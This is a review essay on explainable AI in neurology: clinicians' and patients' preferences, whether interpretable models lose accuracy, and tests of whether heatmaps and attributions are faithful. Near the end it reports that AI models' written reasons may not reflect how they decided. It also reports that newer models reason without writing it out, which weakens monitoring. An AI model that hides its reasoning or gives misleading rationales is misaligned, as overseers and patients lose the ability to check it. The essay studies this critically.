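Doctors are not very good at guessing patients' views. In a companion survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, but a majority of patients were. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of AI that reads heart tracings, were unsure whether patients would prefer explainable AI. Some felt a duty to tell patients that an algorithm had played a part, but one said that explaining results makes patients more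 anxious nine times out of ten. A developer who asks only doctors what patients need could therefore easily get it wrong.

The kind of explanation seems to matter. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged AI explanations of clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to differ for the output to change. For instance, a patient whom the model classified as having dementia might learn that the result would have been "mild cognitive impairment" if a memory score had been four points higher.

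This kind of explanation describes the model, not the disease, though a patient would understandably like it because it resembles an answer to "what could I have done?" Practising the memory test until the score rose by four points would change the model's output but leave the patient's brain as it was. *Explainable AI in healthcare* makes the related point that, for many of the people involved, a relevant explanation is a causal one. Feature attributions don't provide that either, as the hormone case shows.

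### Whether users' preferences are a good guide

The evidence from clinicians comes from a small and unusual group of 20 people, all working in Germany or Switzerland. Eighteen were men, and nine were professors. The researchers recruited people who had published in the field, then asked them to recommend others. They contacted 26 women, but only two took part. Nurses, or general neurologists who rarely see a stimulator, might well want different explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, another interview study, a senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

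The counts are also less precise than they appear, because a clinician who does not mention SHAP in an open interview has not necessarily rejected it. Most of the clinicians had hardly used the systems they were discussing, since AI is still rare in closed-loop devices. Schopp and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one reason the clinicians showed so little demand for explanations.

People may like an explanation that does them no good, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. The clinicians in the Munich interviews trusted AI more when its recommendations matched their clinical reasoning or "gut feeling". But a model can improve a patient's care only when it disagrees with the doctor, which is when a doctor guided by gut feeling is most likely to dismiss it. In the alerts study, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their existing mental model, while four saw value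 in plausible ones that could reinforce or challenge their view. An interface designed around the larger group's wishes might never give a doctor a reason to reconsider.

Presentation can also influence what people prefer. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) found that users felt they understood one explanation method better than SHAP, but much of the difference seemed to come from a preference for text over charts. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians gave highlighted text the highest trust ratings and most often chose it as their favourite. The study detected no effect of format on their diagnostic accuracy, though with so few participants it could have missed a modest one. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians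 surveyed agreed that AI should explain its diagnoses, and half trusted false diagnoses.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 272 participants made better decisions when they saw how an AI had performed on similar past cases, although they did not report understanding it any better. A developer who chose between displays by asking users how well they understood the system could have discarded the one that improved their decisions. Many evaluations use similar questions. The studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) include questionnaires on whether clinicians are satisfied with the explanations and find them short enough.

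A pleasing explanation is riskier for patients than for clinicians, because patients have less knowledge to check it against. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes people who arrive at an appointment convinced of a wrong diagnosis because a chatbot explained it fluently. A short, plain rationale from a stimulator or a dementia model could mislead patients in the same way when the model is wrong.

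None of this refutes Schopp and colleagues, who define a meaningful explanation by what it enables people to do and call for tests of decision quality and patient outcomes as well as fidelity. But their evidence so far concerns what clinicians say they want. To test NeuroXplain directly, researchers could give two groups of neurologists the same recommendations, some deliberately unsafe, and see whether the group with the dashboard rejects more of the unsafe ones without also rejecting more of the good ones.

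## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

A neurologist may want a readable model but not be willing to miss seizures to get one. People who say that interpretability costs accuracy can mean three different things:

- The best possible model is opaque.
- The best model anyone has found so far is opaque.
- A particular hospital would lose accuracy by choosing an interpretable model.

No experiment can prove that the best possible model is opaque, because nobody can test every interpretable one. Existing results can show which model is best so far, but they partly reflect how much effort went into each type. If a hundred teams tune neural networks and two teams develop points-based scores, a neural network will probably have the best results.

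A hospital has to consider its own patients and scanners, because a model that leads in published tests may not keep its lead on them. Skull-stripping, for example, gave one dementia network a ten-point advantage on American research scans and almost none on Austrian ones. The hospital also has to consider which products it can buy, because an excellent interpretable model is no use if it exists only in a university laboratory.

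### Why a simple model may be good enough

Rudin's expectation that accurate simple models are common rests on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. It is the tendency of many different models to fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f for which

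error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ,

where the error is the average on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If the best model misclassifies 10% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 11% or fewer.

A large set of models with similar accuracy is likely to include a simple one. Suppose the weight for "history of seizures" in a risk score can be anything from 0.7 to 1.4 without noticeably changing accuracy. The developer can then set it to 1, and a doctor can add up the score by hand. If accuracy drops outside the range 0.70 to 0.75, no whole number will work. Semenova and colleagues prove more generally that if every complex model has a simple one close to it, a wide enough region of good models must contain a simple one. This condition may fail for images, because points scores cannot approximate every function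 a network can compute from raw pixels.

Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models that are nearly as good as the best one. Rudin explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that when outcomes are partly random, complex models fit chance patterns in the training data, so developers get better results on new cases by restricting themselves to simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves for one kind of linear model that adding noise to the inputs increases the share of models that fall in this set.

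Developers can rarely measure the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate, directly. Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different methods, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. As a rough rule of thumb, if they all score about the same, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

Noisy labels also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models for a yes-or-no diagnosis are right 95% and 90% of the time. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the models will score 86% and 82%; if a fifth are wrong, 77% and 74%. The second model still makes twice as many errors as the first, but their scores differ by only three points. Labels in neurology are often this poor, so a tie between a simple model and a complex one is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it appears.

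### Tables of measurements and EEG recordings

The case for simple models is strongest for tables, in which each column is a meaningful measurement. Rudin reports that very simple models match black boxes on most tables with noisy outcomes. She counts generalized additive models, which can fit curves, as simple. When her team tried to predict manhole fires in New York City, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. In credit scoring, a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

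There is less evidence from neurology, but it is consistent with this. In *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026) turned brain scans into a table of 178 anatomical measurements. Linear models did about as well on this table as nonlinear ones.

For EEG, many published accuracy figures come from separate studies, so comparing them reveals little about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Eroğlu (2025), in *Electroencephalography-Based Machine Learning for Biomarker Detection in Dyslexia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, lists an accuracy of 94% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 97.8% for a deep network. The two models classified different children, so the difference may have nothing to do with the type of model. It is also doubtful that the random forest is interpretable. Eroğlu rates its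 interpretability highly, but Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors could not interpret "fifty trees hooked together".

High scores for simple methods can also be misleading. *Electroencephalography for early Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Chi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a nearest-neighbour method, which compares each recording with the most similar ones, separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 99% accuracy. The study had only 40 participants, far too few to represent the patients of a memory clinic.

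Comparisons on the same recordings are more useful, and their results depend on how much of the model has to be readable. ProtoPMed-EEG performed at least as well as the black-box network it was derived from, but it kept that network's opaque feature extractor. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests a more readable design, a logistic regression on 173 standard measures, such as the power in each frequency band, calculated from each short stretch of a 19-channel recording. This model performed worse than the foundation models, and the researchers added more sophisticated measures to see whether they would close the gap. Making both the inputs and the final step readable therefore probably reduces accuracy somewhat on raw EEG. Developers can check this on other clinical tasks with *EEG-Bench* (2025), which includes two classical methods with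 hand-made features as baselines.

Differences among the large EEG models are small. *NeuroAtlas* (2026) compares them on 42 datasets with about 260,000 hours of recordings. Models built for EEG did not consistently outperform general time-series models that had never seen EEG in pretraining. This may not indicate a large Rashomon set, because the rule of thumb calls for very different methods and these are all large pretrained models. *NeuroAtlas* also reports that standard metrics are not enough to judge clinical usefulness. Two models could have the same AUROC on short windows of EEG even if one of them misses every brief seizure.

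### Brain scans

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. A large haemorrhage is similarly plain on a brain scan, so there is little doubt about the label, but a shrunken hippocampus is not enough to establish that someone has Alzheimer's disease. If Rudin is right, networks should have a larger advantage in finding haemorrhages than in diagnosing dementia.

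Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. For the interpretable model, software measured the volume, surface area and thickness of brain regions, and a linear model weighted and added the 178 measurements. The other models included a convolutional network and two vision transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part. The team pretrained both transformers on 69,878 scans and also trained one to outline 39 brain regions.

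| Task | Training set | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, mild impairment or healthy | 1,453 | 364, plus seven outside groups | Region-outlining transformer led in seven of the eight groups, significantly in one |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 1,572 | 460 | A transformer led, but not significantly over the linear model |
| IDH mutation in a brain tumour | 1,874 | 106 | Region-outlining transformer led, but not significantly |
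| Epilepsy or healthy | 82 | 81 | A transformer led, but not significantly |
| Age | 62,890 | 6,950, plus two outside groups | Linear model's average error was one to two years larger than the transformers' |

Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the linear model matches the networks at diagnosis is slightly too strong. A transformer leads in seven of the eight groups, so it probably has a small advantage, and a test on 106 scans can easily miss a moderate difference. But a large advantage would have shown up in one of the outside groups, which contained 4,926 people.

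This near-tie may not last. Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks did not outperform simpler models at diagnosis because they had at most a few thousand training examples. On the age task, with more than 60,000 scans, the transformers were clearly more accurate, even though age, like Alzheimer's, cannot be determined with certainty from a scan. Noise gives simple models less of an advantage as data accumulate, because real patterns become easier to distinguish from chance. Diagnostic datasets of that size could therefore reveal a gap in accuracy that today's public datasets do not show.

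The readable model also depends on measuring software that cannot process every scan. Yu and colleagues excluded the scans it failed on, but a hospital may not have that option. A radiologist can at least check whether the software has outlined the hippocampus in the right place.

### Prima, BrainIAC and the missing rival

Prima, from the University of Michigan, shows what opaque models can do with far more data. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025), in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, trained it on 221,147 MRI studies from more than 170,000 patients, and a journal published the work in February 2026. An MRI study usually contains several series of images. Prima handles it in four steps:

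1. It cuts each series into small blocks and compresses every block into a short code.
2. A transformer combines the codes within each series.
3. Another transformer combines the series into one list of numbers for the whole study. In training, this list has to resemble the list for the patient's own radiology report more than those for other patients' reports.
4. A classifier uses the list, along with the doctor's reason for ordering the scan, to score 52 diagnoses.

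The team then tested Prima on 29,435 patients, everyone who had a brain MRI in the health system over one year. The average AUROC was 0.92, ranging from 0.78 for arachnoid cysts to nearly 1.00 for high-grade gliomas, a group of aggressive tumours. Without the doctor's reason for the scan as input, the average was 0.90. GPT-4 extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, so an abnormality that a radiologist missed would have counted as absent.

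*Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroVFM, a successor from the same laboratory. The model learned from 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes and averaged about 0.93 on 74 MRI diagnoses and 82 CT diagnoses. Its accuracy was still rising as the number of examples of each disease grew. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (Sidharthan, 2026) notes that NeuroVFM still needs broader validation in other health systems, so other hospitals cannot assume they would get the same accuracy.

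Mass General Brigham, a Harvard-affiliated hospital group, developed BrainIAC using nearly 49,000 scans. Its article *AI tool BrainIAC identifies key neuro health indicators from MRI datasets* reports that the model outperformed more specialised ones, especially when training data were scarce. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain MRIs and AI predict brain age, cancer survival, and other diseases* gives an AUROC of 0.88 for mild cognitive impairment on one public dataset, and Hall's *A Closer Look at the Potential of AI Foundation Models* (2026) gives 0.79 for IDH mutations.

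Both teams rely on post-hoc methods to explain their models. Lyu and colleagues used LIME, which scores blocks of a scan by how much they contribute to a prediction. On scans where experts had outlined a tumour, the three highest-scoring blocks fell within the outline 98% of the time. *BrainIAC supports generalisable brain MRI analysis* reports that the model's heatmaps for cognitive impairment highlighted the hippocampus.

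Prima and BrainIAC were mainly compared with other neural networks, so those comparisons do not show whether an interpretable model would have been less accurate. Yu and colleagues tested both BrainIAC and a linear model on Parkinson's disease. Their leading transformer was significantly better than BrainIAC but not significantly better than the linear model. This gives a hospital no reason to choose BrainIAC for that task, although it does not prove that the linear model is better. They left BrainIAC out of the Alzheimer's comparison because its pretraining data included some of the test groups.

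Yu and colleagues' study also shows why brain-age errors from different papers are hard to compare. Its best transformer was off by 2.54 years on average, against 5.6 for Prima and 6.55 for BrainIAC. But most of the people in the study's main age dataset were close to 65, while Prima's test covered the whole lifespan. Guessing 65 for everyone in Yu and colleagues' dataset would be off by only about six years on average.

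Nobody appears to have tested an interpretable model on a range of diagnoses like Prima's 52. The 178 anatomical measurements would be a poor starting point, because the volume of a brain region cannot distinguish an abscess from a tumour. Kondepudi and colleagues compared NeuroVFM with two methods that radiologists apply by eye, a score for early stroke damage on CT and a visible sign of one kind of glioma. NeuroVFM did as well or better, but each of those methods covers only one condition.

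*RegionFM* (2026) may be a step towards a broader interpretable alternative. It takes the numbers that a brain-imaging foundation model produces for each region and adds up the regions' contributions, so a doctor can see how much the hippocampus, for example, contributed to the result. Its developers acknowledge a trade-off in accuracy, and the numbers for each region remain opaque, as in ProtoPMed-EEG. Developers could try adding prototypes to Prima in the same way, and testing that version on the same patients as the original would show how the change affected accuracy.

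The best model found so far for reading many kinds of scan is opaque. But large networks probably have the greatest advantage in detecting visible abnormalities such as bleeding, which a radiologist can confirm by looking at the scan, and Rudin's rule exempts outputs that people can check. The exemption is less reassuring if the network misses a bleed, because the radiologist will catch the omission only by reading the whole scan anyway. A readable model seems to lose little accuracy for dementia, where looking at the scan often doesn't settle the diagnosis.

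### What fits inside an implant

Limits on memory, battery power and response time can rule out a large model in an implant. The detector in Medtronic's investigational stimulator has eight weights, so making ten decisions a second takes 80 multiplications a second. A neural network with a million weights, each used once per decision, would take ten million. At one byte per weight, the network would also need a megabyte of memory for its weights, compared with eight bytes for the detector.

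Each calculation and each read from memory uses energy. If the network drained the battery noticeably faster, the patient would have to recharge more often or have surgery sooner to replace the device. A developer could shrink the network, but it might then lose the accuracy that made it attractive. Accuracy should therefore be compared between models that can run on the implant, since a large network's result on a laboratory computer may not be relevant.

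Cloud computing, proposed in some of the studies that Schopp and colleagues reviewed, would not fully remove these limits. A device that must react within half a second would still need a simple rule to fall back on when its connection is slow or broken. A hospital computer could instead use a large model between appointments to choose the settings for a small one.

These limits favour small models, which are not always easy to interpret. A network with a thousand weights might fit on an implant and still be impossible to follow. Better chips will also make room for larger models, so hardware limits may not remain a good reason to keep models simple.

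### Three more missed seizures

An interpretable model that is less accurate on its own may serve patients just as well if it helps clinicians catch more of its errors. Suppose an opaque model misses 10 of 100 seizures and an interpretable one misses 13, with equal numbers of false alarms. If clinicians catch 10% of the opaque model's misses, 9 seizures remain undetected. To get the same result with the interpretable model, they would have to catch 4 of its 13 misses, or about 31%.

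In general, the break-even share is

r = 1 − (opaque misses / interpretable misses) × (1 − s),

where s is the share of the opaque model's misses that clinicians recover.

| Recovered from the opaque model | Seizures still missed | Needed from the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 23% |
| 10% | 9 | 31% |
| 30% | 7 | 46% |
| 50% | 5 | 62% |

Raising the recovery rate from 10% to 31% may be hard. A missed seizure doesn't set off an alarm, so clinicians may never open the explanation. Interpretability could still help if clinicians know what information the model doesn't use, such as a recent change in medication.

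Clinicians can also overrule a model when it is right. If a misleading explanation led them to dismiss 2 of the 87 seizures that the interpretable model caught, they would have to catch 6 of the 13 it missed (46%) to break even.

Studies would therefore have to measure the share of each model's misses that clinicians catch and the share of its correct detections that they reject. They should measure both on the same patients, with the kind of clinicians who will use the model. Researchers have run experiments on how clinicians make decisions with AI, but most developers of brain-imaging models do not involve clinicians. *Foundation models for brain imaging* (2026), a systematic review, found that human experts had evaluated only seven of 143 models.

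A single hospital would struggle to detect the difference between a model that misses 10% of seizures and one that misses 13%. With separate groups of patients, it would need roughly 1,800 seizures per model to have an 80% chance of doing so. Running both models on the same recordings would reduce that number, but probably only to several hundred. Many hospitals will have to rely on published comparisons and use their own patients' recordings to check for larger differences.

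### When the trade is worth making

An explanation can prevent harm during care only if someone can use it in time. On a night ward where nobody can read an EEG, clinicians will recover almost none of either model's misses, so the opaque model in the example is better. The same is true of a stimulator that acts within half a second. A readable model can still help before such a device goes into use, when engineers check whether the model has learned shortcuts and set safety limits. A hospital might reasonably accept three more misses per 100 if inspection had ruled out a fault that could affect many more patients, but it should have evidence of that benefit.

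A memory clinic has weeks to order another test or ask a colleague, so a doctor has a real chance of noticing that a readable model has relied on the wrong thing. The loss of accuracy also seems small for dementia. The clinic therefore has good reason to prefer the readable model, provided its doctors examine the model's reasons and don't just copy down the label.

Models should be compared by the harm their misses cause as well as the number of misses, because only some misses do permanent damage. If the interpretable model's 13 misses were all brief seizures and the opaque model's 10 included three cases of status epilepticus, the interpretable model could easily do less harm. Where harm is permanent and nobody will check the output in time, a hospital should choose the model with the least expected harm in testing, even if it is opaque.

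## Do explanations show what the model really uses?

A model's explanations help a memory clinic only if they are accurate and doctors interpret them correctly. An explanation may misdescribe the model, for example by highlighting the hippocampus when the network relied on something else. Even an accurate explanation may mislead a doctor about the brain, because a signal unrelated to the disease can still improve the model's predictions. Building an interpretable model prevents only the first problem.

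### Two channels and a heartbeat

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate the misreading with two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up a brain signal s plus noise d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, which gives weights of 1 and −1. If we read the size of a weight as the strength of the signal, we would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels, but channel 2 contains none of it.

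The remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each channel varies and how much the two vary together. Suppose s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1. Channel 1 then has a variance of 2 and channel 2 a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the noise. The multiplication gives:

channel 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

channel 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

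Haufe and colleagues call the result, (1, 0), an activation pattern. It correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the decoder's output, which is 1 here.)

A channel without any signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class and channel 2 only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, which raises the correlation to 0.92. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0), meaning that only channel 1 contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

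The weights and the pattern are both correct, but they have different uses. An engineer needs the weights to see how much the decoder depends on channel 2. If that electrode came loose, the decoder's output would contain as much heartbeat as brain signal. A neurologist needs the pattern to find where the signal comes from. The difference matters for models that seem easy to read, such as the eight-weight detector in Medtronic's investigational stimulator. One of its inputs could have a large weight because it helps cancel the heartbeat, and a neurologist might mistake that input for a marker of Parkinson's disease.

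A perfectly faithful feature attribution has the same problem. For a linear model, a Shapley value (an input's fair share of the prediction) is usually calculated as the input's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Channel 2 will therefore get a large score whenever the heartbeat is strong, and that score will accurately reflect the model's calculation.

Researchers still use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings from the brain but considers only the size of each value, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled. The correction works only for linear models, although Haufe and colleagues note that nonlinear ones are just as easy to misread. It also detects correlation rather than cause, so if patients tensed a muscle whenever the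 brain signal appeared, a channel that recorded only the muscle would show up in the pattern.

### Scrambling the model and deleting its inputs

Researchers have several ways to check whether an explanation matches the model. One is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the heatmap again. If the map barely changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. A variant draws the heatmap for a network trained on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, reports that guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the random-weights test when Adebayo and colleagues introduced it. The taxonomy treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still give users no useful information.

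Another test deletes the inputs that the explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a method for explaining large EEG models, compares this with deleting inputs at random:

gain = average drop, highest-scoring inputs first − average drop, random order

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a recording shows a seizure. Removing the three highest-scoring channels one by one lowers its confidence to 60%, 40% and 20%, an average drop of 50 points. Removing three random channels lowers it to 85%, 80% and 75%, an average drop of 10 points. The gain over random removal is 40 points, so the explanation has identified channels that affect the model's output.

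*Cortical-SSM* (2025), a network that recognises imagined movements from EEG, passed this test and the reverse test, in which researchers add the important inputs first and confidence should rise quickly. The difference from random order was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the model, but doing better than random order is an easy standard to meet.

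Deletion also creates inputs that the model has never seen. A scan with a grey square over the hippocampus doesn't look like any real patient's scan, so the model's confidence may drop because the image is unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists other choices that affect the result: how large the deleted pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the model's answer or in the correct one. Hooker and colleagues addressed the unfamiliarity by retraining networks on the altered images, and several attribution methods then did little better than a random ranking.

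Two EEG studies from November 2026 show how a good score can mislead. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) compared five attribution methods on two datasets. Integrated Gradients had the highest fidelity for every sleep stage, and its scores also matched the frequency bands that sleep doctors use. But this match may be partly automatic, because some of the methods multiply by the size of the input and so favour strong waves, and the reference for each band was also based on wave strength. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and leave the random-weights test to future work.

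*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) compared a trained network with an untrained one on removing movement artefacts from EEG. The untrained network was much worse at the task, but its explanations scored 0.64 for consistency and faithfulness, slightly higher than the trained network's 0.62. The researchers see no contradiction, because an explanation can faithfully describe a model that performs badly. They recommend checking that a model's behaviour is worth explaining before scoring the explanation.

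### Known answers in 45,000 brain scans

A more direct test is to give a network a task where the useful information is in a known place, then check whether the explanation highlights that place. Siegel, Cole and colleagues did this in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), using about 45,000 brain MRIs from UK Biobank, a large health research database. They left the scans unaltered and chose what the networks had to predict.

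| What the network predicts | Where a correct heatmap should point |
|---|---|
| A measurement of one region, such as the caudate nucleus | That region |
| An "artificial disease" defined by measurements of several regions | Those regions |
| The total amount of white matter lesions | Each person's own lesions |
| Age | No exact answer, so the team compared the maps with published research on ageing |

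For the single-region tasks, the team first processed each measurement so that no other part of the brain would help predict it. To confirm this, they erased the region from the scans, and the networks could then barely predict the measurement. Any highlighting outside the region was therefore an error in the explanation.

The two methods researchers use most on brain scans failed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were often diffuse and missed the correct region even in simple tasks. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced sharper maps, but regularly highlighted regions unrelated to the task, often on both sides of the brain. A researcher could easily mistake such a map for evidence of widespread disease. SmoothGrad, a simpler method, was consistently accurate. It adds slight random noise to a scan many times, measures how sensitive the output is to each point, and averages the results.

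The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, where Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the popular methods suit objects with sharp edges but not the faint, diffuse differences between brains. Good performance on photographs is therefore little reason to trust a method on MRI.

Relevance propagation did disproportionately well on the large, fluid-filled ventricles, which suggests that it responds to contrast in the image. This somewhat weakens the skull-stripping study, because its heatmaps came from the same method and were brightest along a sharp artificial edge. The study's altered scans and its test on Austrian patients are still good evidence. Siegel and colleagues think other brain-imaging studies based on these methods also need re-evaluation.

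SmoothGrad found the caudate nucleus, but it might still misdescribe a dementia model, because Alzheimer's disease is harder to locate than a single structure. A hospital could still reasonably ask a seller to run this kind of test on the same type of network and scan as the product uses, and to report the results.

### A watermark that every network seemed to use

Developers often rely on heatmaps to expose shortcuts. In a well-known case, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network had been using the watermark to recognise horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a conclusion is safe. They trained three sets of networks on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. For the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the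 cat pictures, so it helped to predict the answer. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures, regardless of the animal. The third set was trained without the watermark. The table gives AUROC.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of all pictures | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
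| On half of all pictures | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned a shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the answer. A useful heatmap would highlight the watermark far more for these networks than for the others, but none of the five methods produced one that did. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermarked area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the network.

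Some highlighting of the watermark was justified even for networks trained without it, since adding it to half of the pictures lowered their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. But a developer could not have told from the heatmaps whether the watermark was a harmful shortcut or a minor distraction. Testing the networks on pictures without the watermark exposed the shortcut immediately, as London would expect.

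Clark and colleagues used images of cats and dogs, and Siegel and colleagues' reversed ranking is a reason not to assume that the result carries over to brain scans. Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, the method that worked on MRI, but they did test Integrated Gradients, which came first in the sleep study. It highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. They also found that the methods gave the watermark much less importance when the computer stored bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones. If the same is true of brain scans, fluid could look important on a type of MRI that shows it as bright and unimportant on one that shows it as dark.

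### When two methods contradict each other

Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's age from MRI and compared patients who had multiple sclerosis with healthy people. Relevance propagation indicated that the ventricles mattered more to the network's estimates for the patients, while SmoothGrad indicated that they mattered less. A researcher cannot tell from the heatmaps alone which result is right, and each could support a plausible explanation of how multiple sclerosis ages the brain.

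The methods may conflict partly because they measure different things. SmoothGrad measures how much the output would change if the scan changed slightly, while relevance propagation divides the output score among the parts of the scan. Both calculations could be correct, but a reader who sees two coloured brains, each labelled "what the model used", would not know that. The known-answer tests favour SmoothGrad here, but they are less helpful for age, because nobody knows exactly which regions a correct map should highlight.

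*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care about such conflicts. The interviewers showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is deteriorating, with explanations from two methods for each alert. For one patient, one method's main factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's three factors did. For another patient, both methods found the right factor but ranked it differently.

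The clinicians mostly did not mind, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and they would consider it alongside everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three worried that ambiguous factors would confuse them, and a senior doctor asked "am I better off or not?" about information that seems out of context.

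This attitude is sensible at the bedside, because a nurse who gets an alert will examine the patient whichever vital sign the explanation highlights. It would be less sensible for an auditor who is checking the model for shortcuts and needs to know which explanation is true. Conflicting explanations might be most useful as a warning that an alert is false, but the study used only correct alerts, so the interviews cannot show whether clinicians would notice. A doctor's preference for one of the methods also wouldn't show which is faithful to the model.

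An explanation from a single method can also vary. Liu and colleagues recommend checking that heatmaps and selected EEG channels stay the same across patient groups, recording equipment and ways of processing the data. An explanation that changes with the recording equipment is a poor basis for any claim about a disease, though a stable one may still be wrong.

### Reasons in plain language

Language models, and vision-language models, which also accept images, can write out reasons for their answers. A model given a brain scan might write, "Both hippocampi have shrunk, which suggests Alzheimer's disease." This is much easier to understand than a heatmap. But the model writes it by predicting likely words, as it does all its text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the diagnosis. If the model gives its diagnosis first, the reasons that follow cannot have caused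 it. Even reasons that come first may have little influence, because the model might have given the same diagnosis without them.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative about hard problems than easy ones. A model may be unable to diagnose a mysterious illness without working through written steps, but it may give reasons for an obvious abnormality on an X-ray only because training has taught it to. The article also warns that a model's reasons could look appropriate for every patient while its recommendations varied with insurance status or zip code. A doctor who read one rationale at a time would not see this, so the article recommends tracking the model's advice across groups of patients. It does not measure how often any medical model behaves this way.

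Developers can test written reasons much as they test heatmaps. Suppose a vision-language model receives a scan and a referral note that reads "78 years old, memory loss". The developer can replace the scan with a healthy one but keep the note. If the model still reports shrunken hippocampi, it is probably inferring them from the note. The developer can also change the insurance status in the note and check whether the recommendation changes without the rationale mentioning insurance.

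The evidence that models leave things out of their written reasoning is clearer for general-purpose systems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These were not medical tests, but if a hospital's diagnostic assistant runs on such a model, newer versions could become more accurate while their written reasons become a less complete record of how they reached a diagnosis.

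### Reading the network's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the network instead of relying on heatmaps or on what the model writes. Goodfire did this when it traced an Alzheimer's classifier's predictions to the length of DNA fragments. The most ambitious research of this kind aims to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together.

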